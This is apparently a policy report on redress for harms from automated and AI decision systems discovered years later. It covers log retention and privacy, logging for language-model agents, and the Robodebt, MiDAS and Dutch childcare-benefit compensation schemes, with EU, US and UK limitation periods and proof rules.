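Organisations should stop deleting logs as soon as they receive a first warning of harm. If the housing office had kept logs for only six months, it would have had records for just 300 of its 3,250 wrongful refusals when the ombudsman reported. If it had also stopped deletions after the caseworker's memo in October 2019, it would have had records for 2,500, slightly more than if it had kept logs for four years. US employers must preserve the relevant records once someone files a discrimination charge.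 But people who are passed over without being told don't file charges, so the ordinary minimum retention period matters too. Keeping logs for ten years, as is done with the technical documents, would have covered the whole discovery lag in eight of the ten cases.

### The conflict with privacy

A log kept for ten years can hold people's incomes, illnesses and addresses for that long. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires. The Dutch tax authority kept outdated records of people's second nationality, which shows why such limits matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose passwords, private records and employees' actions to developers or auditors who don't need them.

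The GDPR sets no fixed number of years for keeping personal data, so an operator could name correcting wrong decisions as a purpose and keep its logs for longer. This argument is convincing only if the operator prevents staff from using the logs for anything else.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, lets organisations process these data to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If "corrected" refers only to the model, a provider could have to delete the data before anyone has checked whether redress is reaching the harmed group. Regulators could avoid this by treating the bias as uncorrected until the operator has also reviewed its past decisions.

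A common safeguard is to replace names with pseudonyms and keep the key elsewhere. This stops a curious employee from looking up a neighbour, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data protected this way. The inputs themselves often identify the person. If a postcode area has 4,000 residents with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, about 93% of them have a combination of birth date and sex that nobody else there shares, because there are about 58,400 possible combinations. Removing birth dates would help, but then nobody could rerun a model that uses age. The records can't be fully anonymous, because the operator has to be able to contact the people in them.

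Separate custody gives better protection against misuse by the operator. An outside body, such as a national archive or a court-appointed trustee, holds either the log or the key to it. An official who wanted to build a blacklist from old scores would then need that body's cooperation. Separate custody doesn't protect the operator's ordinary case files, which contain much of the same information, and a central store of many organisations' logs would attract hackers. The custodian also has to outlast the operator, since companies can close before anyone discovers the harm.

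Tamper-evident storage addresses a different risk, that an operator under investigation will alter its records. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the operator regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, it can't rebuild the chain undetected. The chain reveals changes and gaps, but not entries that were false from the start. It would not have settled the Dutch dispute over whether parents received the letters listed in the government's register. Because people have a right to have some data erased, the operator should store personal data separately and put only fingerprints in the chain.

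The log's custodian could answer auditors' statistical questions at any time but release names only after a finding of harm. The DUO audit suggests this is workable, because group totals were enough to establish the disparity. The strictest proposal would keep the whole log closed until there is a finding, but an auditor usually needs the log to make one.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. How much risk is worth taking depends on how seriously the system's decisions can harm people. A ten-year log makes sense for a system that can take away someone's income, but it would be excessive for one that recommends films.

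### Language models and agents

The health service could reproduce its old decisions exactly, because it had the model, the inputs and a fixed formula. An operator that uses a language model may have none of these.

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a log that identifies an agent only as "coder", a label that may cover different model versions, sessions and permissions. The operator should therefore record the exact version, the settings and the instructions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that each update should have a documented reason, a new evaluation and an approval, all linked to the previous version. Even with these records, the operator can't rerun a version the provider has retired, so the operator should negotiate access to old versions before signing the contract.

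An agent may also read hundreds of pages before it acts. A context of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, so 180,000 of them would need roughly 108 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. But the text may include medical notes and other people's letters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests storing references instead, such as fingerprints of the documents or a precise query with a list of what it returned. This works only if someone keeps the documents. If a web page changes, its fingerprint can show that it changed but can't be used to recover what the agent read.

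When several companies supply parts of a system, none of them may have the full record. A recruiter's agent could use one company's model, a second company's résumé reader and a third company's background check. The AI Act only requires each organisation to keep the logs under its control. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing after a model leaves the developer, though the companies may do more than they publish.

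Developers design many agent logs for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that these logs may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised it, whether it contained private data or who can retract it. The paper proposes keeping one record of each action and extracting only what each purpose requires. A person disputing a refusal could then see her own case without reading the whole log.

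Finally, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different decision. Reusing the same random numbers may not be enough to reproduce the original decision, because on some servers the result also depends on which other requests the model is processing at the time. An investigator may only be able to estimate how likely each decision was. Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant after it was given someone else's credit report. The bank runs her application 20 times with each report, and the model refuses her 19 times with the wrong one and 7 times with the right one. The wrong report probably caused the refusal, but the bank can't be certain. It needs a rule for such cases, for example to reconsider everyone whose chance of refusal falls by more than ten percentage points when the model is given the right report.

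Finding out which step of an agent's work caused a result is harder still. Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps in which a retrieval affects the outcome in two equally strong ways, directly and through a later step that usually copies it. In one run in ten, the later step does the opposite, so the two effects cancel out and changing the retrieval makes no difference to the outcome. An investigator looking at one of those runs could rightly conclude that the retrieval didn't change that person's result, but would be wrong to rule it out as a cause for everyone else.

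Mahale repeated the analysis while letting the later steps make new random choices. A step with no influence then appeared exactly as important as the decisive one. Logs would therefore have to include the random numbers behind each step, which Article 12 doesn't require. The calculations are sound for this small chain, but Mahale had no live system to test how often real agents behave this way.

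### What public algorithm registers add

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Johnson and colleagues found that the public often learned that a system existed only after months or years. An outsider can find this out from a register, but a register doesn't replace a decision log.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Overview of the status of those affected* describes a system that the government has used since December 2021 to manage redress for the childcare benefits affair. The system tracks nearly 70,000 parents who registered themselves. It looks for duplicate applications, flags stalled cases and works out who should receive certain letters. The entry lists the types of data, the legal basis and the checks that staff make by hand.

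If the system wrongly marked a parent as a duplicate, she could learn from the register that such a check exists, but not that it had affected her. The entry contains no individual decisions, model versions, thresholds or error rates. According to the entry, the agency documents its steps, but the entry doesn't include how long the agency keeps those documents. It also gives the date of its last change, 22 July 2026, but no description of what changed.

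The European Union's database will include some systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, that their providers have judged not to be high-risk. Outsiders could use these entries to look for systems that providers have wrongly exempted. The Omnibus kept the duty to register these systems but reduced the information providers must give. Authorities can still ask for the assessment behind a provider's decision.

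Registers would be more useful for finding victims if each entry gave the dates of every model version and how long the operator keeps its logs. A person could then work out which version was used to assess her and request her record before the operator deleted it.

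## Reversing decisions and compensating people years later

Once an operator knows whom its system harmed, it has to decide what to give back and what proof to ask for. Australia and Michigan both faced these decisions after automated systems wrongly accused people on benefits of owing money. Both agreed to refunds within about two years of stopping the systems, but compensation for the harm the debts caused took about seven years in Australia and more than eight in Michigan.

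### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the government demanded repayment.

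The rule fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and spends the other half unemployed, on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the system calculates that she was entitled to only A$200 a fortnight. It bills her A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, or A$5,200, when she owes nothing.

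According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

The first warning came before deployment, in late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, two ministers received a memo saying that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. After the scheme began, a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later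 concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The government kept it going for almost three more years, so most of the delay came after discovery.

By the end of 2020 the government had agreed to reimburse about 430,000 debts, worth more than A$720 million, the Law Society Journal reports. A class action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million in interest. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) states that people who had repaid more, and waited longer for a refund, received more. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* states that these payments were less than A$300 for 54% of recipients and less than A$50 for one in four.

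The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants sought to appeal against the old settlement in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the scheme and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The company that had funded the case wanted a commission of A$71.25 million, but the court reduced this to A$35 million when it approved the settlement in June 2026, leaving about A$440 million for claimants.

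Robodebt had lost money even before this settlement. It was meant to save A$4.7 billion, but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its 62,784 MiDAS fraud cases dating from 2013 to 2015, reversed about 70% of the findings, and announced $20.8 million in refunds.

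People whose money the state had taken sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue in April 2019, but only for people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, Legal News reports. After another ruling by the same court in July 2022, the state settled that October for $20 million. Claimants had to register by 5 April 2023 and submit claim forms by 14 April, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). In *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the Michigan Department of Attorney General promised economic and hardship payments in the first quarter of 2024.

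The claimants' law firm, Pitt Law, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people are sharing the money, equal to about 7% of the number of findings the agency had reversed. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge praising a "100 percent settlement or better" for everyone the lawyers had been able to represent. He may well be right about those people, but most of the others could get no more than a refund.

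### The two schemes beside the Dutch one

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | 2020 |
| Basic repayment | Agreed by the end of 2020 | Announced in August 2017 | €30,000 promised in December 2020 |
| Payment for further losses | Due from October 2026 | Early 2024 | 3,300 of about 19,000 applicants by March 2026 |
| People reached | About 400,000 in 2022; about 125,000 registered for the new settlement | Over 3,000 in the settlement | Over 43,000 recognised as victims |
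| Cost of refunds and compensation | About A$1.4 billion | About $41 million | Over €1.7 billion so far |
| Paid in error | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly thousands of parents; the number is disputed |

Michigan's scheme was cheap largely because the court's cut-off date excluded so many people. Australia's error rate is unknown partly because averaging can't show who had been overpaid. When officials recalculated some debts properly, they found people who owed at least as much as they had paid.

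Garbutt-Young's report, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, gives a higher cost for Robodebt, more than A$2.4 billion. This roughly matches the sum of all the unlawful debts and both settlements. If the figure was calculated that way, much of the cost is money the government had no right to.

### Reversing decisions automatically or on application

An operator that reverses decisions automatically can include people who have moved, died or given up, but it needs good records and will also cancel some correct decisions. If it waits for applications instead, it spends less on people who lost nothing but misses many who lost something.

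Robodebt's two settlements allow a rough comparison. About 400,000 people received money from the first, where the judge took a different view of whether people needed to register. For the new settlement, the government sent notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, but only 34.4% of the class registered. Some people may have decided that a small payment wasn't worth the trouble, but the Federal Court also thought it likely that many struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The court admitted people who registered up to ten weeks late and reinstated more than 500 who had earlier opted out.

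Requiring people to register can also give the payer a reason to want fewer of them to come forward. Any compensation money left at the end of the Australian scheme goes back to the government. A safer rule would be to pay a basic sum automatically to everyone in the operator's records and require an application only for losses that those records don't show.

### A flat sum or an individual assessment

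Paying everyone the same flat sum in compensation is quick and spares people from having to recount painful experiences to an official. However, someone who lost a house receives the same amount as someone who spent a weekend on paperwork. Individual assessments take years but can match compensation to the harm each person suffered.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, reluctantly concluded that no set of compensation criteria could work for all of Robodebt's victims. She thought the cost of examining each case would be "astronomic" and preferred to spend the money on higher benefits (The Conversation, *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*). Kristin O'Connell of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, replied that not everyone affected still receives benefits (SBS, *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*). Her objection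 is strong, because higher benefits would give nothing to a victim who has since found work.

Under the new settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show some other loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment instead. The budget for administering the settlement is modest, at most about A$480 per registered claimant, but it covers only those who registered, and many of them will need no assessment.

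The Dutch scheme gives parents €30,000 after a first check and then a full assessment, so they don't have to choose between the two. In an example from Toeslagen's *Compensation scheme*, a parent entitled to €45,000 receives another €15,000. A parent entitled to less than €30,000 keeps the whole sum. This protects people who need money at once, but it can lengthen the queue because nobody loses by asking for more.

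In an invented example, a system has harmed 10,000 people, of whom 8,000 lost €2,000 each and 2,000 lost €30,000 each, for a total of €76 million. Assessing each case costs €1,500, and the office can complete 200 assessments a month.

| Scheme | Time to finish assessments | Cost of assessments | Losses left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7,600 for everyone | None needed | €0 | €44.8 million |
| Individual assessment for everyone | 50 months | €15 million | €0 |
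| €2,000 for everyone, and a top-up for those with large losses who apply | 10 months | €3 million | €0 |
| The same, but half of the others apply too | 30 months | €9 million | €0 |
| A choice between €2,000 and an assessment, where 500 people with large losses take the €2,000 | 7.5 months | €2.25 million | €14 million |

The equal payment uses the whole €76 million and still leaves each of the worst-hit people €22,400 short. A basic sum with a top-up works best as long as few people with small losses apply. Forcing a choice keeps the queue short, but the people who take the quick payment may be the most desperate for it. The office could reduce both problems by paying the basic sum at once, publishing clear examples of losses that qualify for more, and assessing the most urgent cases first.

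### Who proves what, and which losses count

Robodebt made people explain discrepancies in old income records. A redress scheme that requires old receipts and medical notes can put them through the same experience again. One person who objected to the new settlement pointed out that many victims had been too poor at the time to see a doctor or keep evidence.

The settlement partly addresses this. Claimants have to show only that the debt probably contributed materially to their loss, and the scheme assumes that those who repaid money suffered a financial loss. But the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) requires claims for an injury to health to include supporting material from a medical practitioner. The judge expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents. How well that works won't be clear until the administrator has assessed some claims.

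Making claims easier to prove also lets in more mistaken ones, as the dispute over wrongly compensated Dutch parents shows. A fair division of the burden of proof would require the operator to prove whatever its own files should contain, such as what it collected and which letters it sent, and to check those files before paying large sums. Claimants would have to provide evidence only about their own lives.

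Secondary losses are harder to define. Suppose a woman pays a false debt instead of her car loan, loses the car, can't get to work and is dismissed. Her marriage ends a year later. The 2021 settlement would have paid her interest on the debt. In The New Daily's *Robodebt victims shattered payout* (2020), one recipient said such a payment ignored the toll on her mental health and the time she had spent shaking on the phone to a debt collector.

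Under the new settlement, the woman could claim for the car and her lost wages if she shows the link. She could also receive up to A$20,000 for distress caused by her financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement provides no separate amount for the marriage. The caps keep the fund from running out, but they reduce compensation most for the people with the worst injuries. If claims still exceed the fund, the administrator will reduce all individual awards proportionally, though the court expected people to receive close to 100% of their awards.

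Redress can reduce a person's later benefits. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that recipients don't pay tax on the money or report it as income, but must still report changes in their bank balances and assets, and those changes can affect their payments. A government could avoid this by ignoring compensation when it calculates benefits.

### Children, heirs and other relatives

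If a victim has died, her heirs can inherit her claim. Under the Australian settlement, the estate can claim for losses she suffered, plus funeral costs if the debt contributed to her death. This is simple in principle, but the claim is harder to prove because the best witness has died.

Relatives can also have losses of their own. The new settlement added people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because someone close to them died and a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. They had no claim under the 2021 settlement. Each must prove the relationship, the cause of the death and the illness in an individual assessment, and grief alone doesn't qualify. These requirements keep the number of claims manageable, but bereaved parents have to prove to an administrator what caused their child's death.

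In Australia, children whose parents survived get no compensation of their own. The Dutch scheme pays children a flat sum, including those who could never prove a particular loss. As the recent Hague judgment shows, that sum may be far too little for a child who grew up in serious poverty because of the debts. Paying every child a flat sum, and letting the worst affected claim more, would treat children much as the Dutch scheme treats their parents.

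### Correcting data passed to others

A cancelled debt may still appear in the records of a debt collector, a credit agency or another department. The operator can correct these records itself or give each person a letter to send to the organisations that hold them. A letter lets the person decide who learns of the accusation, but they have to know which organisations received the debt record. Direct correction is more reliable for organisations that already hold the data, provided that the operator recorded where it sent the data. The EU's GDPR generally requires organisations to pass corrections on to every recipient unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

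Correcting an entry doesn't undo what the recipient has already done with it. If a bank refused a mortgage because of a false debt, it should reconsider the application, and the operator should ask the bank to confirm that it has. Deleting the entry could destroy evidence a victim needs for a claim, so it is better to mark the entry as wrong, block its use and give the victim a copy.

### What people want besides money

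Most responses to AI harm do not include compensation. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues analysed 1,060 incidents from a public database. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents, but only 25% led to any remedy, 6% to compensation and 4% to the end of a product or feature. A language model did most of the classification and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so the smallest figures are rough. The database also relies on news reports, which miss private settlements.

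Xiao and colleagues judge these responses by three ideas of justice. Punitive justice calls for consequences for those responsible. Restorative justice starts from the needs of the people harmed and includes apologies, dialogue and support. Transformative justice aims to change the conditions that allowed the harm. The study helps show what organisations leave out, but it counted their actions and did not ask victims which of these they wanted.

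Robodebt's victims wanted different things, though the few who spoke publicly can't represent all 433,000. After the Royal Commission's report, Madeleine Masterton, who had brought a test case against the scheme, told AAP that she did not want compensation and was gratified to see the failures laid out clearly. Two mothers who had lost their sons to suicide spoke at the settlement hearing. Other people objected that the money was too little, so an apology alone would probably not have satisfied them.

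Legal settlements are a poor way to acknowledge harm. The Australian government admitted no liability in either of its settlements. A public inquiry is a better way, and in this case it also produced the documents that led to more money for victims, which is a good reason to hold the inquiry before asking victims to settle.

Many victims also want to stop the same thing from happening to others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publishing the rules behind those decisions, and giving a body the power to audit them.

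Some of the harm is beyond repair. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides linked to Robodebt and was confident there had been others. No scheme can give back a childhood spent in poverty or the years a family lived apart. Another of the Commission's recommendations is that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. This could prevent some of these losses because it takes effect before anyone has established a fault. If the debt turns out to be real, the agency has mainly lost time.

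## Suing over AI harms found late: time limits, proof and insurance

Where no government or company sets up a compensation scheme, the people harmed have to sue, and they may learn of the harm only after the deadline has passed. A limitation period is the time a claimant has to start a case. Under a discovery rule, this period starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm. A long-stop is a final deadline that applies even if no one has discovered the harm.

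### Why claims expire

In 1963, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against a group of steel workers with lung disease caused by dust because their time to sue had run out before they could have known they were ill. The judges disliked the result but believed the statute required it. Parliament introduced a discovery rule for injuries later that year.

A discovery rule alone would leave companies open to claims indefinitely. Legislatures add long-stop deadlines because witnesses die and records disappear, and because companies want to know when they can no longer be sued over an old product. Insurers also find it hard to price a policy if claims could still arrive in fifty years.

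Lost evidence is a weaker reason for a long-stop when an automated system made the decision, because a complete decision log is as reliable after twelve years as after one. But an operator may lawfully delete its logs long before twelve years have passed. A long-stop based on lost evidence would then protect the operator from the effects of its own deletions.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

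The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory introduction) say this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The three years don't start while a patient knows she is ill but has no reason to suspect the software.

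The long-stop is ten years from the date the product went on the market or into service. It rises to 25 years if a claimant could not sue in time "due to the latency of a personal injury".

In an invented example, on 1 March 2027 a company sells software that controls a house's ventilation. From June 2030, a fault makes it run the fans at the wrong hours. The electricity bills rise, damp rots the roof timbers, and radon, a radioactive gas from the ground, builds up in the bedrooms. An engineer discovers the fault in September 2039, just as the owner develops the first symptoms of lung cancer.

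| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Last date to sue under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | No | None |
| Rotten roof timbers | Yes | March 2037 (expired) |
| Lung cancer, with first symptoms in 2039 | Yes | September 2042 |
| Asthma attacks since 2030, cause unknown until 2039 | Yes | Probably March 2037 (expired) |

The claim for the timbers expired more than two years before anyone found the damage. The three-year period for the cancer claim starts in September 2039 and ends well before the 25-year long-stop expires in March 2052.

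It is harder to say whether the 25-year period covers the asthma. The recitals justify that period by referring to symptoms that are slow to emerge, but the owner's attacks began at once and only their cause stayed hidden. The period therefore seems to cover delayed symptoms but not delayed discovery of their cause. A court could read "latency" more broadly, but the recitals make that difficult.

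The owner may still be able to pursue the expired claims under national negligence or contract law. Dutch law generally gives a claimant five years from knowledge and twenty from the event, so the owner might be able to sue over the bills and the timbers until September 2044. In Germany, such claims generally expire ten years after they arise, in this case in 2040. German negligence law also rarely compensates for purely financial loss. In any negligence case, the owner would have to prove that the company was at fault.

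### When an update restarts the clock

A substantially modified product counts as a new product, with a new ten-year period. According to the recitals, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, but an ordinary update does not restart the period.

If the company had substantially modified the ventilation software in January 2030, before the fault did any damage, the owner could have sued over the timbers until January 2040. A modification in 2031 would have helped the owner at most with the damage that came after it.

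Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. A developer that lists future retraining in that assessment could therefore argue that retraining never restarts the time limit for suing. Claimants will also need version records to show when a system that learns continuously became a different product.

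For software used online, the Directive doesn't specify whether a customer who subscribes in 2033 gets a new ten-year period or shares the one that began in 2027. A new period would end six years later.

### When the new rules start

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no 25-year period for latent injuries and does not mention software. A person harmed by a system sold in 2025 would therefore have until 2035 at most to sue, even if an illness takes longer to appear. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will both be in use for about ten years.

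Member states had until the same date to write the Directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), bringing the total to at least four.

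In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive, or try to recover her loss from the state that failed to act, but both options are weaker than a claim against the manufacturer.

### The harms that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim. This excludes most of the harm from biased risk scores, which is mainly financial loss or unequal treatment. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model has no claim under the Directive, even if she discovers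 the error quickly.

Product liability may not cover false statements. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine, its developer could argue that the answer is information too. The claimant could reply that the chatbot is software and that producing dangerous answers is a defect in how it works. This argument seems stronger for a chatbot sold to give medical advice than for a general one. According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, product liability doesn't cover a bad career tip from a language model, because the tip injures nobody and damages no property.

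The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people claim compensation for discrimination where national law allowed it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

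People with such claims therefore depend on other laws. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but the claimant has to learn those facts in time. Claims against a government can also rest on general duties of care, as they did when the Hague court ruled for three children in the childcare benefits affair in November 2026.

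### American deadlines

In the United States, the time limit depends on the state and the type of claim. Most states have some form of discovery rule for injuries that people could not have noticed earlier. Many also have a long-stop, which American lawyers call a statute of repose. Tennessee bars product claims ten years after the first sale and Texas after fifteen, with exceptions. Other states have no long-stop for products.

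Job applicants have much less time. Before suing under the main federal discrimination laws, they must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 days, or 300 days in states with their own agency for such complaints. The period normally starts when the applicant learns of the rejection, even if she doesn't know that a model was involved. Courts can extend it in exceptional cases. Borrowers have five years from the violation to sue under the federal law against discrimination in lending, but that law has no general discovery rule.

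In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court held that applicants could challenge each use of a discriminatory test, even if nobody had challenged its adoption in time. So while a biased system stays in use, newly affected applicants can still file charges. Suppose an employer stops using a biased hiring tool in January 2026, and an auditor discovers the bias in January 2027. Every applicant is then too late, unless someone has already filed a charge or a court makes an exception. Stopping the tool protected new applicants, but it also meant that the last filing deadline passed before the auditor found the bias.

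*Mobley v. Workday* shows how one early complaint can preserve other people's claims. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He filed a charge in 2021 and sued in 2023, alleging that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

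In May 2025, the judge in Mobley v. Workday let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Because Mobley filed his charge in time, applicants who never filed one can join, but only if they hear about the case. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

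### The social-media verdicts of 2026

Two juries ruled against social-media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in a case the state brought over children's safety.

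The woman in Los Angeles could sue over apps she had used since childhood partly because California generally pauses the time limit for injuries while the claimant is under 18. This gives young people time to recognise harm that builds up slowly, but it doesn't help people whose harm began in adulthood. A state lawsuit, such as New Mexico's, is another way round individual deadlines because it doesn't require each child to discover a harm and link it to a product.

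The California jury used one person's history to decide whether the apps had harmed her. Its verdict can't show how the apps affect the average teenager, and the experiments on adult users don't show that the jury was wrong about her. Lawyers treated the case as a test for thousands of similar claims, but each claimant would still have to prove their own injury unless the companies settled.

### The British position

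Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the EU's old rules. A claimant generally has three years from discovery to sue, with a ten-year long-stop that is not extended for latent injuries. The owner in the ventilation example could not bring a product claim for lung cancer in 2039, but in England he could still sue for negligence, which has no long-stop for personal injury.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that the review covers the definitions of a product and of damage, the burden of proof and the ten-year long-stop. Northern Ireland must adopt the new EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had made no significant progress by September 2026. Two people in the United Kingdom could therefore suffer the same injury from the same software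 and have different deadlines for suing.

### Proving a claim years later

A claimant who sues in time still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the European Union's Directive, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

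These rules help less if the records no longer exist, because a company has to disclose only evidence it still has. According to the recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But that presumption would not apply if the system recorded everything and the company deleted the logs after the minimum period the law requires. A legislature could extend the presumption to companies that delete logs after receiving a first warning.

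A claimant whose own records no longer exist may be able to rely on someone else's case. The recitals would let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat a model version as a production series, one well-documented case could help other claimants who used that version. Each claimant would still have to show which version they used and that it caused their injury.

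Germany has gone further by letting courts order third parties, such as software suppliers and market regulators, to disclose evidence. This could help when one company made the product and another ran the model inside it. However, a supplier can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect when a supplier withholds evidence.

The German consumer federation also wanted people to be able to demand evidence before suing. At a parliamentary hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for this. He argued that because a court could order companies to release evidence anyway, they would release it early to discourage hopeless lawsuits. His argument may hold when an injured person already suspects a product, but it is less convincing for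 harms found late, because someone may need the records to find out whether she has a plausible claim.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Finland will not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence should rarely succeed if a standard test could have found the flaw in the first month, even if the company never ran the test. It is more plausible for harm that emerges only after years of use.

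### When nobody knows whose product did the harm

An injured person may have used several AI systems and have no record of which one caused the harm. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, and doctors stopped prescribing it in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

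In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant who could not identify the maker of the DES pills to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the DES market. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company had to pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Some other states rejected the rule because it can make a company pay for an injury it did not cause. New York adopted a version of it. In 1986, the state's legislature also gave people a year to bring DES and asbestos claims that had already expired.

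Dividing liability by market share works less well for AI systems because they don't all have the same formula. Suppose an applicant can show that one of three hiring models wrongly rejected her, but not which one, and a court orders compensation of €100,000.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications handled | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of them wrongly rejected | 1% | 2% | 5% |
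| Payment by market share | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Payment by share of wrongful rejections | €23,800 | €28,600 | €47,600 |

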